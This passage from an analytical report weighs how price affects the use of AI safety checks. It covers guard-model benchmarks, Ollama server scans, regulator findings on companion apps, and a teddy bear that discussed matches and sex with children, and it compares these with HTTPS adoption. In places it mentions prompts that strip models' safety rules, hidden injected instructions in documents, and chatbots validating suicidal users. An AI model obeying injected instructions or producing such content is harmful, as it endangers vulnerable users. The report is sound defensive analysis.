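| Mamba-130M | $6.80 | 0.960 | 98% | 0.927 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | $7.68 | 0.963 | 48% | 0.684 |
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | $13.54 | 0.974 | 67% | 0.687 |

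Paying more for a check barely improves accuracy on familiar attacks. A large deployer might conclude that it could put the cheapest classifier in front of AWS's filter and send on only the tenth of its traffic that the classifier flags as suspicious. This would cut its screening cost from $0.00045 to about $0.000045 per exchange, below the $0.00006 break-even point in the earlier example.

Majhi and colleagues tested a cascade of this kind. Prompts went through a filter for known patterns, then through LightGBM, and then on to Mamba if LightGBM put the probability of an attack between 0.35 and 0.65. The cascade's F1 score was 0.91 on familiar attacks but 0.57 on unfamiliar ones, and the score on unfamiliar attacks fell to 0.48 when the researchers narrowed that range.

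Most of the unfamiliar attacks never reached Mamba, the better classifier. The first two stages missed 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks. The cascade sent about 670 prompts to Mamba, which caught another 397 attacks, so 1,910 still got through. LightGBM relies on words it learned to associate with attacks in training, and the new attacks contained few of those words. It therefore gave these attacks a low probability of being attacks instead of an uncertain one. A cascade works only if the first stage gives uncertain scores to the prompts it misclassifies.

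The paper also overstates the saving slightly. It gives the cascade's cost on unfamiliar attacks as $3.58 per million prompts, but that figure seems to include only the last stage each prompt reached. Prompts that reached Mamba had also gone through LightGBM, so the cost is $2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80, or $4.15.

Mamba's 98 per cent is a weak reason to skip the cascade and run Mamba on everything, because Mamba also flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in that test. The other 97 per cent of the test prompts were attacks, so a program that flagged everything would score an F1 of 0.985, slightly more than Mamba's 0.981. Mamba's training may also have included examples from the supposedly unfamiliar collections, since the researchers used the same version of it in every test. Training on such examples raised Gemma's F1 score on these attacks from 0.795 to 0.997.

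### Speed and language coverage

Other small models cover more kinds of harm. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a family of models with 145 to 209 million weights that check for harmful content and personal data in one pass. On one high-end graphics processor, a small version handled 193.6 requests a second, and 99 per cent of requests took less than 0.9 seconds. At that rate, a million requests would take about 86 minutes.

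The largest version had an average F1 score of 0.77 across five tests of harmful content. Llama Guard 4, with almost 60 times as many weights, scored 0.70, and the 20-billion-weight version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.83. The small models performed worst on multilingual responses, where the largest scored 0.59 and the best competitor 0.79. The developers trained them on passages of at most 384 tokens, or about 1,500 characters, and acknowledge that very long inputs are a weakness. They suggest using the models as a first stage and sending uncertain cases to a larger model.

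Many commercial products also have trouble with some languages. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that the Singapore government uses for text in Singlish, a local mixture of English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil words. The classifier has fewer than a million weights, and its developers can retrain it in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. But it first needs OpenAI's service to turn the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and this step takes up most of the processing time. The whole system handles about 300 tokens a second, so one of the furniture shop's 500-token exchanges would take nearly two seconds unless the shop processed texts in batches.

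The developers compared LionGuard 2 with several commercial products. The first two columns of scores come from RabakBench, a set of Singaporean test sentences, and the third comes from BeaverTails, a general English test.

| Check | F1, Singlish | F1, Tamil | F1, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 0.881 | 0.666 | 0.737 |
| AWS | 0.696 | Not supported | 0.764 |
| Microsoft | 0.660 | 0.487 | 0.546 |
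| OpenAI | 0.640 | 0.074 | 0.654 |
| Google | 0.625 | 0.734 | 0.513 |

LionGuard's developers also created RabakBench, so the benchmark may favour their product. The other products' scores should still concern buyers. OpenAI's free service caught almost nothing in Tamil, and the product that scored best in English didn't support Tamil at all. A deployer with Tamil-speaking customers could use OpenAI's service to screen every exchange and still have hardly any protection.

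Local training examples accounted for most of the difference in performance. The classifier's average F1 score was 0.80 when the developers trained it only on Singaporean comments, compared with 0.45 when they used only public English data. A small company in Singapore can download the classifier because a government agency paid for the work. In other countries, small deployers may be limited to the languages a large vendor supports.

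### Tests of commercial products

Tests that compare products can help a buyer choose, but they don't measure which products deployers buy or how much of their traffic they screen. Products also report results differently, which makes them harder to compare. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, had to convert Microsoft's severity levels, Google's four grades and Lakera's five confidence labels to a common scale before comparing them with OpenAI's scores.

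Kumar and colleagues, whose employer Enkrypt AI sells one of the products they tested, argue that every gain in security reduces usability or speed. They ran each check on harmless prompts and on several collections of attacks. The table shows F1 scores, weighted by the number of prompts in each class. The harmless prompts in the first column resemble harmful ones, and SAGE and WildJailbreak are collections of attacks.

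| Check | Harmless prompts | SAGE | WildJailbreak | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.162 | 0.07 s |
| AWS Guardrails | 0.938 | 0.922 | 0.785 | 0.20 s |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.896 | 0.835 | 0.608 | 0.28 s |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.843 | 0.05 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed instructions | 0.957 | 0.967 | 0.862 | 0.59 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 0.821 | 0.983 | 0.895 | 1.86 s |

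The two Gemini rows support the argument well, because the model caught more attacks when told to reason step by step, but it also blocked more harmless prompts and took three times as long. Microsoft's perfect score on harmless prompts is weak evidence of accuracy, since a check that blocked nothing would get the same score. Microsoft's poor results on attacks may depend on whether the researchers used its separate attack detector, Prompt Shields, or only its harm filter.

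The trade-off is weaker between products. AWS beat OpenAI in every column, so a buyer can sometimes get better security and fewer false positives by switching vendors. But AWS scored only 0.112 on another collection of harmless prompts that most other checks handled easily. A deployer would have to test a product on its own customers' messages to find such a problem.

Another comparison, *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, tested the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms, which it didn't name. It comes from Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, a security company that bought Protect AI and also sells competing products. The team finished testing before 10 March 2025. It set every filter to its strictest level and used the same language model throughout. The test had 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 attacks that had already worked elsewhere.

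The last two columns of the table combine these results with the invented figures from the earlier example. They show the monthly gain from a free check on a million exchanges, after subtracting $0.10 for each harmless exchange blocked.

| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked | Attacks blocked at input | Gain to the deployer | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 53% | $6 | $2,650 |
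| 2 | 0.6% | 91% | −$418 | $4,140 |
| 3 | 13.1% | 92% | −$12,900 | −$8,280 |

Society would do best with Platform 2, which stopped almost as many attacks as Platform 3 with far fewer false positives. But the deployer would choose Platform 1, which missed nearly half the attacks, even though this calculation treats all three as free. Moving from Platform 1 to Platform 2 would add a few false positives, which would cost the deployer $500 a month in lost sales, more than the $450 that AWS charges to screen the same traffic.

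Unit 42 also tested the platforms' output filters separately, and they blocked at most two of the 123 attacks. The model often refused by itself, which left the filters nothing to block, so the low number doesn't mean that the filters were poor.

The false-positive rates may not apply to other businesses. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review computer code. A furniture shop gets few of either, so the strictest setting might block a much smaller share of its harmless messages than the rate in the table. The shop could check by running a few thousand old customer messages through the filter and counting how many are blocked.

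## Surveys, scans and incident reports on deployments without checks

People outside a company can't easily tell whether its AI deployment has safety checks. Hosts and vendors could count their customers' checks from their own logs, but everyone else has to survey companies, scan the internet for open servers, or test applications as an ordinary user would. Researchers and regulators have found many missing protections this way, but they have learned very little about whether price was the reason.

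### Surveys of small firms

Pax8, which sells business software through IT suppliers, surveyed more than 400 leaders of small American companies in 2026. *SMBs and AI* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that 61 per cent used AI tools in daily operations and another 29 per cent were experimenting. Many of these firms won't be deployers, since a shop whose staff draft emails with a chatbot has no application of its own to protect. A survey by GTIA, a technology trade association, comes closer to measuring deployment. *SMBs take cautious approach to AI adoption, study finds* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that half of the survey's 520 respondents at small and midsize firms used AI for operations and some customer-facing applications.

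Other surveys covered rules for using AI. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, found that nearly 88 per cent of the small business owners it surveyed used AI tools, and that 54 per cent used them without formal guidelines or policies. SHRM's *HR Teams Are Moving Faster Than Their Policies* cites a finding by HR Partner, a software company, that 80 per cent of human resources teams used AI but only 23 per cent had guidelines.

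None of these figures measures the use of safety checks. The Alliance and HR Partner both recommend "guardrails", but they seem to mean rules and habits for staff. A shop with a one-page staff policy could truthfully say it has AI guardrails even if nothing screens its chatbot's messages. To measure coverage, surveyors would have to ask businesses which messages they screen and what software they use to do it.

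It would also have to ask about reasons carefully, because "too expensive" is easier to say than "we never thought of it" and could refer to either the vendor's bill or a developer's time.

Vendors' surveys tend to favour their products. A vendor can recruit respondents from its own mailing list, ask about the problem its product solves, and leave dull results unpublished. HR Partner sells software to the kind of team it surveyed. Its co-founder, Fiona Adler, attributed the lack of guidelines to speed, not necessarily negligence. Her explanation is plausible, but the two percentages don't show whether it is right.

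### Scans of self-hosted models

Internet scans can find deployments without relying on what firms report about themselves. Several have looked for Ollama, free software for running open models on one's own computer. Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who can reach the computer over the internet can use the model. It normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, point out that the standard setup for one common installation method opens it to the network.

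The security company SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys found 175,108 such servers over 293 days, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. Xu and colleagues scanned daily for a year, until 13 February 2026, and found 152,137 internet addresses, but an average of only 13,254 per day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day.

The daily average is probably too low because Xu and colleagues scanned only Ollama's usual port (a numbered entry point on a computer). *Ollama Drama*, an earlier scan by Censys, found 10,600 servers, over a quarter of which used other ports. Censys also sent two test prompts to each server, and 1,500 answered at least one.

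SentinelLABS describes these servers as operating outside the guardrails that platforms provide. No host screens their traffic, but a scan can't detect checks that operators run themselves. Suppose the furniture shop runs its model on Ollama and screens every customer's message in a gateway, but accidentally leaves the Ollama port open. A stranger could use the model unscreened, so the scan would list an unprotected server even though the chatbot's coverage was 100 per cent. If the shop closed the port and removed the check, coverage would fall to zero and the server would disappear from the scan.

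Many of the servers may not support any application. The model that Xu and colleagues saw most often, smollm2:135m, has only 135 million weights, which is very small for a customer chatbot. They also recorded the names of the models on each server, and none of the ten most common is an open guard model. Counting the guard models among all 26,087 names would give a rough minimum for how many of these servers have one installed, though an installed model may never receive any traffic.

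SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers whose owners had clearly chosen to use standard prompts that tell the model to drop its safety rules. These make up about 0.1 per cent of the 175,108 servers found, although the real number is higher because the researchers could read only some of the prompts. The prompts are aimed at the model's trained refusals, so they don't show whether a separate check was running. SentinelLABS's parent company, SentinelOne, bought the guardrail start-up Prompt Security and has a commercial interest in the problem, which is a reason to consider the 201 as well as the total.

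The scans are better evidence of what people do when protection is free. Ollama updates are free, and some fix known security flaws. For each of five flaws, Xu and colleagues found the addresses running a vulnerable version and checked them again at the end of the year. Only 0.43 to 2.90 per cent of those addresses had a fixed version. Between 30 and 65 per cent had disappeared, and some of their owners may have updated and moved to another address. Even so, a large group of owners kept running an old version. Software updates differ from safety checks, but similar neglect of safety checks would limit what a price cut could achieve.

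### What four companion apps told a regulator

Unlike survey researchers, regulators can require companies to answer. On 16 October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legally enforceable notices to four companies whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. The companies had to describe their safety measures from July to September 2025, and eSafety published a summary in March 2026.

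The table, from eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, shows the share of each company's models that had no check for the material named. The totals include some models that eSafety did not expect to have a check, such as those that screen content themselves.

| App | Staff working on safety | No prompt check for child sexual abuse | No prompt check for self-harm | No output check for self-harm |
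|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chai | 6.5 | 22% | 22% | 11% |
| Chub AI | 0 | 44% | 100% | 89% |
| Nomi | 0 | 33% | 50% | 17% or 83% |

The two figures for Nomi's output checks come from different parts of the same page and contradict each other. eSafety didn't verify any of the companies' answers.

The percentages are shares of models, so they don't measure coverage, which is the share of exchanges that get checked. Nomi's proprietary model had no prompt check for self-harm. If that model handled 90 per cent of exchanges, coverage for self-harm prompts would be at most 10 per cent, even though half of Nomi's models had a check.

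Character.AI, the largest of the four companies, had the most complete checks, and the two with no dedicated safety staff had the least complete. This is consistent with fixed costs keeping small deployers from adding checks, but four companies are far too few to establish that, and they sell different things. Chai and Chub AI let users turn explicit content on and off, so a strict pornography filter would remove part of the product. Leaving it out is a product choice that a cheaper filter wouldn't change. Product choice doesn't explain the differences in self-harm checks.

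The reasons the companies gave were mostly technical. Chai said software that detects a user's mood was unsuitable for storytelling, and Nomi argued that a well-trained language model recognises distress without it. Chub AI relied on choosing models it thought less likely to produce adult content. It screened prompts for child abuse only with a list of banned words, one of the cheapest checks available. eSafety mentions budget, skills and staff as possible reasons why companies don't attack-test every model. A company under investigation has good reason not to tell the regulator that protecting children was too expensive, so the absence of that answer is only weak evidence that cost didn't matter.

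The companies' actions after the notices are better evidence. Chai then reported redirecting some harmful prompts in real time, and Nomi reported improvements, made or planned, in detecting child abuse and self-harm material. eSafety reports no fall in the price of checks that would explain these changes. The companies could apparently afford more protection than they had been providing, and they acted once a regulator was asking about their safety measures.

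Apps with a check on every model could also be unsafe. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes 960 simulated conversations with people in a suicidal crisis, each 20 turns long. The researchers, from a Singapore government agency and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested three Character.AI characters, the companion app Replika and four general chatbots. A language model counted harmful behaviours, such as agreeing that a situation was hopeless. The companion apps averaged 15.1 per conversation and the general chatbots averaged 5.0.

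The general chatbots varied widely, from 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 12.0 for Grok 4.3. Character.AI was in the most harmful group, less than a year after telling eSafety that all its relevant models had checks for self-harm. The researchers deliberately included a bullying character, and the company may have changed its checks between the two studies. A filter that looks for instructions or encouragement could also run on every message and still let through a response that quietly agrees with someone's despair. This kind of audit measures what reaches the user, so it can't show whether a check ran.

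### The teddy bear that talked about matches

On 13 November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of toys with built-in chatbots. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It told the testers how to find and light matches and, when they raised the subject, talked in depth about sex, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

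The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* reported that Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse some requests and provided free moderation scores to developers who requested them. According to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI also had a policy against endangering minors, which it told reporters it monitors and enforces. None of these measures stopped the conversations before PIRG's testers found them.

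OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week, and FoloToy paused sales. It began selling the bear again after what it called a full week of review. Its website then named a chatbot service from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, according to MustShareNews' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*. PIRG tested the bear again in December and found it "better behaved", which FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* presents as outside confirmation of the new safeguards. But if FoloToy had changed both the model and the safeguards by then, the second test can't show which change helped.

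FoloToy hasn't explained what was missing, but it announced that it had "strengthened and upgraded" its content moderation, which implies that some already existed. The company may have had no output check, a check set for adults, or only written instructions to the model. The last two would be easy mistakes, because directions for lighting a match are harmless when an adult asks, and a general filter would probably let them through. Other toymakers disclose just as little. According to a letter described in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from ai toy companies*, buyers can't find out which models and guardrails the toys use.

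The price of screening could matter to a toymaker, which is paid once for a toy but has to pay for screening as long as a child plays with it. At AWS's price for the furniture shop's short exchange, screening 100 exchanges a day would cost about $16 a year, a large sum for a $99 toy. Google's check would cost less than $2 a year, and OpenAI's moderation scores would be free. A toymaker building on OpenAI's model could have screened for sexual content without paying per message, though it would still have had to write and test the code. FoloToy's public statements don't mention cost. The speed of the repair suggests haste or poor testing before launch, but that is an inference from dates and doesn't rule out a tight budget.

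The model companies did little to slow such a developer down. In March 2026, PIRG tried signing up as a developer with five of them, as Futurism reported. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, and only Anthropic asked whether the product was meant for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. OpenAI held that the toymaker is responsible for making its product safe for children. A developer who doesn't know that could launch an unchecked toy without ever having decided to skip the check.

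Other toys had checks that worked poorly. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews media for families, found guardrails around sensitive topics in every AI toy it tested, yet judged 27 per cent of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children. Free screening would help such toys only if it applied standards suitable for children.

### How to isolate the effect of price

None of these surveys, scans or audits tracked the share of deployments with checks as prices changed, so they can't show how many deployers would add a check if it cost less. A researcher with access to a host's logs could measure this in several ways.

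One is to compare coverage before and after a price cut. AWS's 80 per cent cut in December 2024 would be suitable, but the researcher would also need a group of similar deployers whose price stayed the same. If A is coverage among AWS customers, B is coverage in the comparison group, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after, then

effect of the cut = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

For example, if coverage rose from 40 to 52 per cent among AWS customers and from 41 to 46 per cent in the other group, the estimated effect would be 7 percentage points (12 minus 5).

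The comparison group is important because screening can change a great deal without any price cut. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) describes how, when researchers repeated their tests of election questions on Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, the moderation rate had fallen to roughly 30 per cent across four languages. Microsoft runs Copilot itself, so a change in the list price of checks is unlikely to explain the drop.

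AWS also raised its quotas two months after the price cut, but only in two regions. This could have affected the result. Customers elsewhere had the lower price without the higher quotas, so comparing the regions would help to separate the two effects.

A second method looks for deployers that keep their use just below a free allowance. Microsoft's free tier stops at 5,000 text records a month, and 5,001 records on the paid tier would cost about $1.90. If price matters even at this level, an unusual number of deployers should finish the month slightly under 5,000. The researcher would have to exclude those at exactly 5,000, who may simply have run into the limit. The researcher would also need to count calls to the model, to distinguish a shop that sent 4,900 records because it had few customers from one that had twice as many messages and screened only half of them, possibly to avoid the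 charge.

The most reliable method would be a randomised trial run by a host. One group of deployers would carry on as before, a second would get free checks, and a third would get free checks and a developer to install them. The host would then compare the share of exchanges each group checked, using its own logs instead of the deployers' reports. If 30 per cent of deployers normally screen most of their traffic, and free checks raise that to 40 per cent, a trial with about 360 deployers in each group would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of price, and comparing the second with the third would show how much the work of installation deters deployers.

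## What happened when other internet security services became free

Suppliers used to charge extra for website encryption, protection against traffic floods and some security logs, but later made them free. These changes are only indirect evidence about AI safety checks. Researchers have measured the spread of encryption in detail, but have measured the other cases much less.

### Free certificates for websites

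A website needs a certificate to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. The certificate is a small file in which a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, confirms that the server belongs to the site's address. Without encryption, someone on the network between the site and a visitor could read or alter the pages.

*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues) reports that the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 in 2015 for a one-year certificate covering one address. Prices ranged from $69 to $399. Administrators often needed over an hour to install a certificate, and they had to repeat the work every year or so.

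Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and the process is automated. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, receives a random value, and puts that value in a file at a set address on the site. Let's Encrypt fetches the file to confirm that the program controls the site, then issues a certificate valid for 90 days. The program repeats the process before the certificate expires.

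*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that encrypted pages rose from 30 to 45 per cent of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to 95 to 99 per cent around 2020. In Firefox, the worldwide share rose from below 30 per cent to about 80 per cent in about five years, according to ISRG (2025). *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) gives a higher starting figure of 39 per cent.

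These figures depend partly on how people browse. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, gives the example of two people who open the same nine unencrypted results from an encrypted Google search. The first opens each result in a new tab, so one page load in ten is encrypted. The second returns to Google before opening each new result, so half are encrypted. But the rise is large however it is counted.

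### How much of the rise was due to price

Let's Encrypt's own certificates account for little of the increase in encrypted page loads. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates in use than all other authorities combined. Yet its certificates were used for only 0.44 per cent of encrypted connections in the test version of Firefox in March 2017, and 3.7 per cent in September 2019. Felt and colleagues found that the encrypted share of desktop browsing grew by more than ten percentage points in 2016. Most of that growth must have come from sites with certificates from other authorities, including very popular sites for which $178 is a trivial sum.

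Those sites had other reasons to encrypt. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) describes an "encryption rush" after the 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Google gave encrypted sites a slight advantage in its search results, and the US government required encryption on federal websites. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people about to enter a password or card number on an unencrypted page. These warnings came too late to explain the growth in 2016, unless site owners acted in anticipation of them. The other causes overlap too much in time to separate using page loads alone.

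Free certificates look more important when counting websites instead of visits. In Let's Encrypt's first year, 98 per cent of the domains with its certificates were outside the million most popular. But many of their owners had not chosen encryption themselves. Three hosting companies, OVH, Shopify and the owner of WordPress.com, accounted for 47 per cent of the domains, and all three had announced certificates for their customers.

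Price and automation are hard to separate here because each made the other practical. Let's Encrypt can afford to charge nothing because no employee handles individual requests. A hosting company would find it much harder to obtain certificates automatically for millions of customers if it had to pay for each one. An earlier authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011 but charged to cancel them. Aas and colleagues point out that nobody before Let's Encrypt had combined a free service with full automation.

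Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, came closest to separating the two. They scanned the million most popular websites in August 2017 and signed up with the main hosting companies to see what customers had to do. The table covers sites ranked below the top 10,000.

| Host | How a customer got encryption | Sites with working encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Free and automatic | 80.6% |
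| Amazon | Free on most services, but not automatic | 60.0% |
| Google | Free, and automatic on some services | 59.2% |
| DigitalOcean | Customer obtained and installed a certificate | 50.7% |
| OVH | Free, and automatic for new sites | 49.2% |
| Hetzner | Free on request | 42.8% |
| Sites on their owners' servers | Owner obtained and installed a certificate | 25.4% |
| GoDaddy | Mostly for an extra fee or on a dearer plan | 23.8% |

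Cloudflare had the highest share of sites with working encryption and GoDaddy the lowest, which fits the idea that free, automatic encryption works best. Sites on their owners' servers fit too, since only a quarter had working encryption even though Let's Encrypt offered free certificates. OVH doesn't fit well. It did no better than DigitalOcean, whose customers had to set up encryption themselves, possibly because many OVH sites were older than its automatic service. Customers also choose their hosts, and people who rent a bare server from DigitalOcean probably know more about certificates than people who want a ready-made site from GoDaddy.

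Price influenced which certificate authority small sites chose. Among sites that changed authority, 29 per cent of the less popular ones moved to Let's Encrypt, which is free, compared with 7.7 per cent of those in the top 10,000. These sites already had certificates, however, so switching saved them money without adding any encryption.

Some people also obtained free certificates and didn't use them. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) reports that only 54 per cent of domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate were using it. Aertsen and colleagues found that at least 63 per cent were in use in a sample of 25,000 site names. Some of the rest were unused for good reason, because 11 per cent used another authority's certificate and 10 per cent no longer had a working address. A vendor that counted sign-ups for a free safety check would likewise overstate how many deployments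 were being checked.

Growth in encrypted traffic in Chrome has largely stopped since 2020. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as office networks and home routers, for which certificates are still hard to get. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads. Thompson and colleagues report that for many of them, the change wasn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention". Google therefore planned to have Chrome ask users for permission by default before opening any unencrypted public site for the first time. This was due to start in October 2026, almost eleven years after certificates became free.

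### Flood protection when the attacker controls the volume

Varian's argument was a response to distributed denial-of-service attacks, which are floods of traffic from hijacked computers. Protection companies absorb these attacks in their own large networks. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told Korolov (2017), in *Cloudflare Stops Charging More for Bigger DDoS Attacks*, that these companies typically charged extra for very big attacks. Cloudflare reported seeing small businesses survive an attack and then be crippled by the bill. Cloudflare itself used to drop some customers from its network when an attack grew large enough to affect others, and the threshold depended partly on the customer's plan.

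Cloudflare (2017) ended this practice on 25 September and promised unlimited protection at no extra charge on every plan, including the free one.

Metered pricing works well for electricity because customers control how much they use. During a traffic flood, an attacker decides how much traffic the customer pays for. The attacker can do financial damage even if the website stays up, and the customer can't budget for the bill. A flat fee spreads the risk, as insurance does. If one customer in 100 is attacked in a given year, and each attack costs $10,000 to absorb (both figures are invented), a $100 annual fee from every customer covers the cost.

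Cloudflare measured no effect on how many websites had protection. It hoped that flood attacks would largely end if its competitors also included protection by default, but attacks have continued. Costs had also fallen before the new policy. Cloudflare had been dropping fewer and fewer customers for four years, because its network had grown large enough to absorb even the biggest attacks.

Metered AI checks have a similar weakness. Suppose a script sends the furniture shop's chatbot ten prompts a second, each 10,000 characters long. AWS would charge $1,296 a day to screen the resulting 8.64 million text units with one content filter, compared with the shop's usual bill of $4.50 a month. In AWS regions with the lowest quotas, the script would use up the shop's quota instead, and if the shop's program fails open, customers' messages would go through unchecked. A limit on messages per visitor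 would stop a simple script, but not an attacker with thousands of hijacked computers.

### Logs and logins sold as premium features

In May 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations, including the US State Department. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof that they had logged in. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion in June, partly through a log that records access to individual emails.

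The department could see this log only because it had bought a premium licence, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official American inquiry. The board recommended that all cloud providers supply a minimum standard of logging by default, "without additional charge". Microsoft had already announced in July 2023 that it would extend such logs to customers on its standard plan for free.

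The case shows that price can determine who is able to detect an attack. But the State Department also had staff who wrote their own rule to search the log and investigated its alerts despite earlier false alarms. A small firm with the same log and nobody to read it would probably have missed the intrusion. The board based its recommendation on one well-documented incident, without a count of how many customers use logs once they are free.

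The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has raised a similar objection to the pricing of single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many applications. When an employee leaves, the employer can close all their access in one place. Software companies often include the feature only in expensive plans for large businesses, a practice critics call the "SSO tax", according to SC Media. CISA's *Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024) adds that such plans typically require a minimum number of users. As a hypothetical example, a firm with six employees might pay $10 each for a basic plan, or $60 a month. If the plan with single sign-on costs $20 a user and requires at least 25 users, the firm would pay $500 a month.

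CISA recommended that vendors sell single sign-on separately from features that small firms don't need. It also found that firms lacked the skills, time and awareness to adopt single sign-on, and warned that financial incentives alone wouldn't solve these problems. These findings come from discussions with vendors, IT suppliers, non-profits and small businesses, so they can identify obstacles but can't measure how many firms would adopt single sign-on if it cost less. Small AI deployers are in much the same position because Cloudflare sells prompt-injection detection only to enterprise customers.

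### A free feature that few people used

Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to the user's phone. Twitter offered it free to everyone for years as an optional setting. In the second half of 2020, 2.3 per cent of active accounts had it switched on, according to Twitter's transparency report.

Price can't explain such a low figure. Two-factor login takes a few minutes to set up and makes some logins slower, and many people may not have known about it or may not have thought their account was worth the trouble. A deployer has more at stake than most Twitter users, but two-factor login mainly protects the person who turns it on. If so few people accept a small inconvenience to protect themselves, a free and optional AI check that mainly protects strangers may not be adopted much more widely.

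### What carries over to AI checks

Hosting companies spread encryption by setting it up once for all their customers, which spread the fixed cost across them. Model hosts could do the same with a basic safety check. The evidence from certificates and two-factor login suggests that turning the check on by default would reach many more small deployers than offering it as a free option. Free AI moderation services already exist, but developers have to choose to call them.

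Safety checks would be harder to automate fully than certificates. Every website needs the same thing from a certificate, so a program can install one without the owner making any important decisions. A program could connect a safety check just as easily, but someone still has to choose a threshold and decide what users see after a block, because a children's toy and a crime novelist's writing tool need different settings.

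The running costs also differ. ISRG expected to spend about $3.3 million in 2019, when Let's Encrypt was issuing roughly a million certificates a day, so each certificate cost about a cent. A certificate costs the same however many visitors the site has. At the list prices for the furniture shop's short exchange, $3.3 million would pay for screening about 66 billion exchanges with Google or 7.3 billion with AWS. If each deployer handled 100 million exchanges a month, that would cover a year's traffic for about 55 deployers at Google's price or six at AWS's. A charity could probably screen text for less, but its costs would still grow with every message.

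Let's Encrypt also doesn't judge what a website contains. It checks whether the right file is at the right address, and a correctly installed certificate turns no visitors away. Fraudsters therefore get certificates too, and *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* mentions early signs of their use on sites with malware and on addresses that imitate well-known ones. An AI check has to judge content, and with the invented false-positive rate of one in 1,000, screening those 7.3 billion exchanges would block about 7.3 million harmless ones, even if the check were free.

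Encryption also had the advantage that outsiders can detect it. A browser can warn visitors when a page isn't encrypted, and a search engine can rank encrypted sites higher. Browsers and search engines can't detect a chatbot's safety checks, so they couldn't be used to put the same pressure on the owners of unchecked chatbots.

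## Bundled and open safety checks in practice

Microsoft switches on a basic safety check for many of the models it hosts. A supplier can also offer a check for free, either as an online service or as an open guard model. Both approaches are voluntary, and both leave deployers with unlisted costs.

### Microsoft's default filter and who can switch it off

Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the instructions for the older version of its Foundry platform, describes a default filter that blocks harmful content of medium or high severity. Any customer can tighten the filter to block low-severity content too, or loosen it to block only high-severity content, such as explicit instructions for serious harm. Prompts and responses have separate settings.

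Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off or to have it report violations without blocking them. Only "managed customers", broadly those with their own Microsoft account team, may apply. Microsoft isn't currently accepting new managed customers, so a small firm can loosen the filter but not turn it off.

This rule applies to the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on OpenAI's models. Any customer can switch off the checks for jailbreaks and copyrighted material, but in some cases a customer that does so loses Microsoft's protection against copyright claims. This gives customers a financial reason to keep the checks on, whatever they cost.

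Microsoft leaves several other checks off by default, including those for hidden instructions in documents, unsupported claims and personal data. If the furniture shop kept all the defaults, its chatbot would block hate speech but could still obey the hidden refund instruction in the supplier's PDF or promise a refund within 90 days.

The filter is also on by default for some of the other models in Microsoft's catalogue, but any customer can turn it off and so avoid the separate charge Microsoft may make for it. Microsoft warns that the filter doesn't run if the deployer's program reaches the model through an interface other than Microsoft's standard one, so a developer could lose the check without turning it off.

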